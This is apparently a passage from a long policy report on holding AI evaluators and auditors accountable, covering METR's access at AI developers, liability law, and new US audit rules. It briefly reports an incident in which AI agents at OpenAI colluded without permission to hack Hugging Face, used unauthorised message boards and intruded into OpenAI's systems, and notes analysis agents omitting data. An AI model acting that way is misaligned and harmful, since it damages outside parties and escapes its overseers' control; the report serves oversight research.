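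Evaluators' access has improved a great deal since METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that nobody should regard that work as an audit. METR did it under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

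In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

Even an evaluator with good access has to leave things out of its public report. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2026, it saw five passages that are missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For its 2025 review, METR also interviewed key employees. Such answers are useful only if the developer gives them in good faith, because the evaluator often has no other way to check them. After METR tested GPT-5, METR employee Sato listed the redactions, which included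 long extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none had affected the conclusions, but a reader of the public report could not have confirmed this.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI worked together, without permission, to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to make so much detail public. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

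OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. OpenAI had asked for one of them, whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. It also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR could therefore report in detail what the agents did, but readers learned much less about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

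METR first received about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data. METR ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. To check for missing transcripts, it picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, much as an auditor might test a company's sales records. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or put questions to the main model involved.

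OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. On the first page, METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The PCAOB, by contrast, decides the final content of its inspection reports.

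METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, or about $67,000 a day. This is less of a conflict than a fee of the same size, because METR spent the credits on the investigation and could not keep them as income. The more serious problem was that METR used the credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and relied heavily on agents running it because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time available. Stan noted that the model came from the same family as one in the attack, and METR's own figures show that about 5% of the attacking agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

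METR acknowledged that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and that one had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. Using a model from another company might have reduced the risk of collusion, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. METR could perhaps have checked part of the work with a downloadable model running on OpenAI's computers.

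In a footnote, METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Auditors often feel similar pressure from clients but don't normally disclose it in the audit opinion.

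METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Both reactions are reasonable, because OpenAI was more open than it had to be, but a reader could easily overestimate what METR had approved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed its analysis, but METR did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims.

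### Doubts about independence

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers, according to Curi's September 2026 Axios article, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Curi noted that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

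METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models. The timing METR describes means that the investigator was not married to a sitting OpenAI director during the work, but under a strict conflict rule it would also matter when discussions about the appointment began. The point about expertise is also fair, but auditing has the same problem and usually handles it by keeping people off assignments involving recent employers and close relatives.

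The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the problem starts with who belongs to the group. He describes overlapping staff and advisers, and a shared dependence on donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. His second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), says the standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also says the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

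The last objection is the hardest to answer, because METR partly concedes it in a footnote. The criticism of donors is weaker in METR's case. A foundation with shares in an AI company could favour a lenient evaluator, but METR has many donors, and someone who gives money to investigate AI risks may well prefer a harsh report. An evaluator whose donors mostly think this way could instead exaggerate danger.

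Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by Just Security in October, whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic had explained a week earlier that it cannot publish everything because some information would help attackers or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This addresses the secrecy problem well, but Anthropic still selects the evaluators, whereas the PCAOB can inspect audit firms without their invitation.

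### What careless work could cost an evaluator

No American authority inspects METR's files or could strike it off a register. Donors could stop funding it if they learned of careless work. Developers could withdraw access, but they have more reason to punish a harsh evaluator than a careless one. The FTC could pursue a commercial evaluator for skipping promised tests, as it pursued TRUSTe, but its authority generally doesn't extend to genuine non-profits. State attorneys general can act against charities that mislead donors.

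Suing a government evaluator is possible but difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States over the negligence of its employees, but one of its exceptions bars claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), that exception barred the claim of a couple who had paid too much for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal. A business that relied on a mistaken CAISI finding would probably lose too.

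Another exception protects officials' policy choices. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), people sought damages after a fire on a Boeing 707 that federal officials had certified. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because the officials' decision to rely on spot checks of the manufacturer's work was a policy choice. CAISI could argue the same about its decisions on which tests to run. An injured person would have a better chance by showing that an employee had ignored a specific, mandatory instruction. The Court allowed that kind of claim in a 1988 case about a polio vaccine.

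Britain also lets people sue the government for negligence, but English judges have treated financial loss and physical injury differently. In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), the buyers of a fishing boat could not recover their losses from the department that had carelessly certified it, because the certificate was meant to protect safety, not to guide buyers. A year later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the same court held that a private inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. Someone injured after a careless UK AISI evaluation could cite *Perrett*, but would have to show that the institute, which declines to call any system safe, had taken on a role similar to the inspector's. An American victim would probably have to sue in England, because American law generally protects foreign governments from claims over work done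 abroad.

Government evaluators answer to other public bodies. Britain's National Audit Office and the US Commerce Department's inspector general can examine internal records, including many confidential ones. But both offices mainly look for waste, misconduct and poor management, and would not routinely check whether a biology test was sound.

### One secret certificate, four possible claimants

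Suppose a private evaluator carelessly tests a new model without the web access that the released version will have, then certifies that the model does not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The developer publishes that finding but keeps the evidence secret. An attacker later uses the model to injure several people, and the developer withdraws the model.

**The developer** can sue most easily because it has an agreement with the evaluator. But it received the favourable opinion it wanted, and the agreement may limit or exclude damages. If its staff knew that the evaluator was testing the wrong version, the evaluator could blame them for much of the loss. The developer may also prefer to avoid a trial that would publicise its own mistakes. If it went bankrupt, a trustee acting for its creditors would have fewer reasons not to sue. The receiver of Colonial Bank, for example,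 sued PricewaterhouseCoopers.

A business customer might lose $2 million because it built a product on the withdrawn model. It would probably lack the direct link with the evaluator that New York requires. Section 552 protects only a limited group, and a certificate addressed to the whole world doesn't identify one. The section also applies only to people who supply information in the course of their business or profession, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. METR could argue that this excludes its free assessments. A court might answer that testing models is METR's profession whoever pays, and a claimant could point to the free credits. A disclaimer telling outsiders not to rely on the certificate would make the claim even harder.

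An investor who bought shares on the stock market would face similar obstacles in a negligence claim. A federal fraud claim requires at least recklessness, and carelessness with the test settings would probably not meet that standard.

Someone who bought shares registered for a public offering could sue an AI evaluator under Section 11. It covers anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", which could plausibly include an experienced evaluator without a licence. But an evaluator quoted in the prospectus would not be liable unless it had agreed to let the developer name it as an expert.

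An evaluator would therefore have good reason to refuse, as the rating agencies did in 2010. The developer could still sell its shares, since the law does not require a safety evaluation in a prospectus. It could also describe the testing in its own words. But the developer's directors and underwriters might want the evaluator to agree. Section 11 requires less investigation from them for statements made on an expert's authority, so naming the evaluator would reduce their own risk.

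This question became practical on 26 October, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its first public sale of shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company still plans to use embedded evaluators. Anthropic is responsible for that statement because it is the company's own. A company that names an evaluator as an expert must file the evaluator's written consent as an exhibit, so investors can check whether the evaluator has accepted liability. Section 11 claims depend on the documents as they stand when the registration takes effect, so a company can add or remove an expert before then.

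**An injured stranger** has the best chance of persuading a court that the evaluator owed a duty. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* deals with people who take on work for someone else, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect others. If they do it carelessly and a third person suffers physical harm, that person can sue under any of three conditions:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
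- The defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the work.

The victim does not need a contract and need not have read the certificate, as long as the developer relied on it. The rule applies to METR even if it works without pay. In one precedent from product testing, a federal judge in Delaware refused in 1967 to dismiss a man's claim against Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company, after a fire extinguisher it had approved exploded and injured him.

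The first condition is difficult to meet because many courts ask whether the defendant made things more dangerous than if it had done nothing, so merely overlooking a danger may not count. The second is difficult too, because many courts require the defendant to have replaced the client's own efforts, and developers usually keep their own safety teams. OpenAI, for example, says outside evaluations supplement the tests it runs itself. The victim's best evidence would be a record showing that the developer released the model because the certificate was favourable, which would also help to prove causation.

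The evaluator could blame the attacker, but that is a weak defence when its job was to assess whether the model would help such an attacker. A stronger defence would be that the attacker could have got the same help from another model. A disclaimer would not normally bind an injured stranger who never agreed to it, though it could help show that the evaluator had taken on only a limited task.

### Proving carelessness without an agreed standard

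Each claimant suing for negligence would also have to prove that a competent evaluator would have worked differently. Auditors have detailed standards, but AI evaluators are still arguing about theirs. To start a conversation, UK AISI has published its thinking on how to design outside evaluations, but without firm recommendations. In an NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found many questions about the state of the science. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and never measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

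OpenAI has suggested that a useful report should state what claim the test was meant to support, and it stresses that the tools and software around a model can change the result. A claimant could use that advice against an evaluator that had tested without web access. Judges also don't have to accept an industry's usual practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios, even though most tugs did not carry them. But deciding how many hours of expert questioning are enough for a new model is harder than deciding that a tug should have had a radio.

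The claimant would then need the evidence. An auditor keeps its own working papers, but METR's investigators read OpenAI's transcripts at OpenAI's premises, so the company presumably still holds much of the material needed to check their work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which can also cover its funding and its relationships with developers. A court can let lawyers and experts read secret files under a protective order. But if disclosing biological details would threaten national security, the US government could intervene to keep them out of the case, and the claim might fail without them.

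Claimants face another obstacle in California, where METR is based. An evaluator that has published a report on a matter of public interest can ask a state court to dismiss the claim early under a law that protects free speech. This request normally stops the exchange of documents, and the claimant must then show a reasonable chance of winning. A claimant may be unable to show this if the best evidence is in the sealed test files.

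## American rules on AI auditors: New York City, Illinois, California and the White House accord

Claims against AI evaluators are so hard to win that most of the pressure on them would have to come from public authorities. American lawmakers have begun to write rules for these evaluators, whom they usually call AI auditors. New York City was first, with a 2021 law on software that screens job applicants. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that cover frontier models, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

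None of these measures gives an injured person a new right to sue an auditor or takes away existing claims. They differ more in who may audit and what happens to auditors who do the work badly.

| Measure | Who may audit | Who checks the auditor | What a careless auditor can lose under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 (enforcement since July 2023) | Anyone independent of the employer and the software's vendor | Nobody | Nothing |
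| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Nobody | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Registered auditors only | A state agency, after a complaint | Its registration |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Anyone, with an optional state designation for experts | The same state agency | Its designation |
| White House accord (auditors due by 31 December 2026) | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Nobody | Nothing |

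### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that rely heavily on software to choose among applicants for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before the employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women for an interview, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

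An auditor counts as independent if it was not involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and has no job with the employer or vendor and no significant financial interest in them. It needs no licence or particular training. BSA, a trade group for software companies, told the city that independent audits were not feasible because the field was new and had no standards or professional oversight bodies. The city answered part of this objection by prescribing the calculation, which leaves an auditor less room for error. But readers of a published audit can check only the division, not the applicant counts behind it, and no city inspector checks those counts either.

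Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An employer need not publish an audit if a human makes the decision and the software's score counts for less than some other factor. Each employer judges for itself whether it is exempt on these grounds, and one with an embarrassing ratio has a good reason to decide that it is. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

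The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters were sent to the wrong place.

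An employer can be fined up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use counts separately, so a year of daily use could cost more than $500,000. But the fines deter little if the city waits for complaints from applicants, who seldom know what software rejected them. The fines also fall only on employers, so an auditor that got the ratios wrong would owe the city nothing.

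### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also requires a yearly audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and only five senators and no House members voted against it.

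The audit rule in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier-model developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Each developer must also retain a third party every year to audit whether it is meeting these requirements.

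The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These conditions would exclude an accounting firm with no AI specialists, but the developer decides whether a candidate meets them, and no state body approves auditors beforehand.

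The audit covers the developer's compliance, so it would not directly test whether a model can help a novice build a weapon. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess such dangers, and the auditor checks that the developer did what it described. A developer that promised two days of outside biology testing and delivered two days could pass. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and may recommend improvements if it finds material deviations, but it cannot require a stricter framework.

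An auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require it to read documents on the premises and may restrict its note-taking, copying and removal of material. These precautions are reasonable for biology questions or a model's design, but they could leave the auditor with very sparse working papers. If somebody later asked whether the auditor had been careless, the developer would hold much of the evidence, as OpenAI did after METR's six days there.

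The lead auditor signs a report that lists everyone who worked on the audit, the methods they used, the kind of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and explains the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted report. The Act gives officials no express right to demand the unredacted report or the auditors' working papers, though it exempts both from freedom of information requests if officials obtain them. An official who suspected a shallow audit would therefore start with roughly the same document as the public.

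The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the required audit and making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. For any developer subject to the audit rule, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The enrolled text, the final version that both chambers passed, contains no penalty for auditors, even if they fail to follow the professional standards it requires. The attorney general could perhaps argue that an audit far below those standards was not the audit the law required, but the developer would then pay the fine for the auditor's carelessness.

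The Act creates no private right to sue over violations, though it preserves remedies under other law. Someone injured by a badly audited model could still sue for ordinary negligence and cite the Act's standards, since Illinois courts often accept a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. This could be harder if the auditor is an accounting firm, because another Illinois law generally protects accountants from claims by people who did not hire them. It makes exceptions for fraud and for cases where the accountant knew that a main purpose of the work was to benefit or influence the particular person suing. A bystander injured in a biological attack would almost certainly not qualify under the second exception.

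### California's register of auditors

California will be the first of these places where an AI auditor can lose permission to work, though the state does not require audits of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. His office called them the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to Ramos, but most of the standards have not been written yet.

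*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

A 2025 draft of that definition, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered only audits that a state statute required. California doesn't require frontier developers to have audits, so audits of them would have fallen outside the register. The final wording should cover a voluntary audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California law makes it publish. It is less clear whether it covers SecureBio's biology tests, because they measure what a model can do. They might count if the framework promised safeguards and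 the tests checked whether those safeguards worked.

Registration involves no examination and is closer to a listing than to an accountant's licence. An auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in 500 words or fewer, and a procedure explaining which standards it uses and why it considers its methods reliable. The agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement, which is wise after the confusion over PCAOB registration. But auditors must print their registration number on every advertisement, and readers may still take it for an endorsement.

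The duties that follow registration are stricter. An auditor may not review its own work, or take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It must assign people who together have the necessary skills. Anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining an audit team, so a developer's former safety manager could not immediately return as its auditor. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client soon afterwards therefore still has a reason to go easy on it.

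The audit report must disclose its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. For at least ten years, the auditor must keep the documents needed to justify its results. That rule might prevent the sparse records that Illinois allows, unless the developer can use confidentiality terms to get around it. The report goes to the client, and CalMatters' text contains no duty to publish it.

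This makes enforcement difficult, because the agency may investigate after somebody reports misconduct but has no programme of routine inspections. New York City received only two complaints in two years about audits that employers were supposed to post online. Outsiders are even less likely to complain about a report that only the client can read, and the client will rarely object to a favourable one. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to complain, and the law forbids the auditor to silence or punish them. A KPMG partner exposed that firm's misuse of inspection lists in much the same way, but the PCAOB also inspects audit firms routinely.

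If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The Act sets no fine, but the attorney general could probably use California's general law against unlawful business practices, which allows up to $2,500 for each violation. People who lost money or property through such a practice can also sue under that law to stop it or get their money back, but they cannot recover damages. A developer might recover its audit fee this way, but someone injured by the model would need to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

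Removal would hardly affect a firm that earns most of its income from other work. The Act also does not bar the people behind a removed firm from joining a new one, though the agency can write regulations and might add such a ban.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's own standards. If the agency decides that one of them has violated the Act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Accountants have more to lose than other auditors because the board can revoke a licence that covers all their public practice. But the board knows more about accounting than about language models, and its investigators would have to judge whether an accountant had tested an AI system competently.

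According to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional framework for judging an auditor's quality. The Chamber feared that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, replied that business depends on audited financial statements, that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI systems, and that the bill was a good first step.

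The comparison with financial auditing supports the Chamber's position more than the Coalition's. When the PCAOB opened in 2003, it could adopt auditing standards that the profession had spent decades writing. California's agency has no comparable standards to adopt, and the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But the legislature moved the start from 2027 to 2029, which gives the field time to develop some. Rules on record-keeping and independence, such as a ban on auditors reviewing their own work, are useful even before the field agrees on how to test a model.

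### SB 813 and the lost defence

Under SB 813 as introduced in 2025, California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI companies. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage. Supporters said this would give developers a strong reason to accept outside checks without a state mandate, and that expert bodies could update their requirements faster than a legislature. Critics answered that the injured person would lose a claim because of a private body's decision, and that such bodies might compete for clients by being lenient.

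The critics' objection had merit. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of owing $500 million over an accident. A certificate that blocks every claim saves it an expected $50 million, whether the certifier is strict or lenient. The developer will choose the lenient one, much as bond issuers shopped for AAA ratings.

If the certificate instead counts only as evidence, a strict audit that jurors find persuasive might cut the developer's chance of losing from 10% to 7%, which is worth $15 million. A lenient audit that they distrust might cut it only to 9%, which is worth $5 million. The strict audit is then worth $10 million more to the developer, provided that jurors can tell the two apart.

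The legislature passed something like the second version. A later draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, included a commission and an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum, but neither is in the law as passed. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if somebody claims that developing, modifying or using an AI system caused harm, an audit to one of the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

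Under that clause, a developer can cite a clean audit to show that it took care, and an injured person can cite an audit that listed faults the developer ignored. Some developers may respond by not commissioning an audit, since SB 813 doesn't require one. The clause concerns claims over the AI system and doesn't directly address claims against the auditor.

The remaining provisions let the state recognise expert auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has no deadline for designating the first one. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. IVOs may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but cannot accept a fee that depends on the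 outcome.

The agency's procedures must consider six grounds for suspension or termination:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

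This is a good list, and wider than anything that now applies to METR or SecureBio. The agency would struggle to apply the fourth ground without reading an IVO's files, so it has a reason to give itself some power to inspect them. The law requires each IVO to report yearly on its methods, governance and funding, and allows it to redact the report, but does not require regular inspections. These reports may not expose bad work, since BF Borgers could have filed a respectable one while its staff were copying old working papers.

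Losing a designation would also matter only as much as clients value it, because auditors can work without one. A separate California law, AB 1405, can keep an auditor out of the market, but it has no comparable test of expertise for entry.

The state's working groups could affect negligence claims. They must help identify standards for AI auditing, and must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to GovBuddy's text, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. But a claimant suing an evaluator for carelessness would have an official document to compare its work with, which no claimant has today. Engineers from the companies that auditors assess will help decide how demanding that document is. Congress was warier of industry influence when it set up the PCAOB, and limited accountants to two of the board's five seats.

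### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

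Each company promised four layers of checks, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company monitors its models for dangers such as unintended hacking or help with biological weapons. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Finally, an independent board committee oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor or evaluator.

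The board committee is a sensible idea taken from company auditing, since managers under review can more easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. The pledge on outside assessment is much looser, with no test of independence or competence and no distinction between auditors and evaluators. An accounting firm could check whether alerts about dangerous requests reach the right employee, but would struggle to judge whether the system misses requests a trained biologist would recognise. Controls can also be too weak even when they operate as intended.

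Evaluators had asked for firmer terms 11 days earlier in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed. The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and access. They said developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let them publicly disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

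In October, Anthropic presented its work with METR, SecureBio and Accenture alongside its pledge in the accord, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, which would probably breach the Forum's condition on other business, but the accord would apparently allow either Accenture or METR to serve as the external evaluator.

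Reactions to the accord were less politically divided than one might expect. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step but said it left questions unanswered. For Axios, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Desai, whose firm would gain from a rule requiring accredited assessments, asked who would audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, and the accord does not answer it.

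The accord's best feature is its speed. Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and California's register opens by 2029, while the companies have promised to act within months. The White House published dates after the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

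The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first it may have few settled criteria to measure the company against. The company will write those standards itself, perhaps with the auditor's help, in which case the auditor would later be judging its own advice. California's register would forbid an auditor from reviewing a control it had materially designed, but the accord has no such rule.

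Stan also notes that the accord does not say when the auditors must finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and receive no findings for a year. Anthropic and OpenAI may not even need a new contract, since both already have outside evaluators. The accord also sets no penalty for missing the deadline. The FTC might be able to act against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but a company that openly missed the deadline would not have deceived anyone about it.

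The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if the federal measure requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The accord falls well short of that standard because it is voluntary and sets no terms for access, reporting or publication, so the largest developers will probably still need an auditor to meet Illinois's rules in 2028.

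## Proposals for making AI evaluators accountable

Under most of the new American rules, AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and nobody will routinely read the auditors' files. Each of the five proposals below would change at least one of those arrangements. Nobody has tried any of them on a frontier model, but four economists tested some of their main elements on pollution auditors in India.

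### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the chimneys and waste pipes, and reports to the state regulator. By 2009 the state licensed its auditors, limited how many factories each could audit, and barred factories from keeping the same auditor for more than three years in a row. But the factory picked the auditor and paid the fee, which was often too low to cover a thorough audit.

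Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe their two-year experiment with the regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned auditors to the 233 factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

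Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to measure smoke.

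The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator received accurate reports. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

The old system had licences and compulsory rotation, yet most of its reports on the worst factories were still wrong. This suggests that a register of approved auditors would not be enough for AI. The results support taking the choice of auditor and control of the fee away from the company, and having someone else repeat part of the audit. The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most.

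The comparison with AI has limits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare them with the legal limit, but there is no agreed measure of how much a model helps a novice with a biological weapon. Gujarat's auditors knew the truth and hid it, whereas an AI evaluator may be honestly wrong because it lacks knowledge, which better incentives cannot fix. The AI market is also much smaller. An auditor who annoyed one of hundreds of factories could expect to be sent to others, but an AI evaluator will deal with the same few developers repeatedly.

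### A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators

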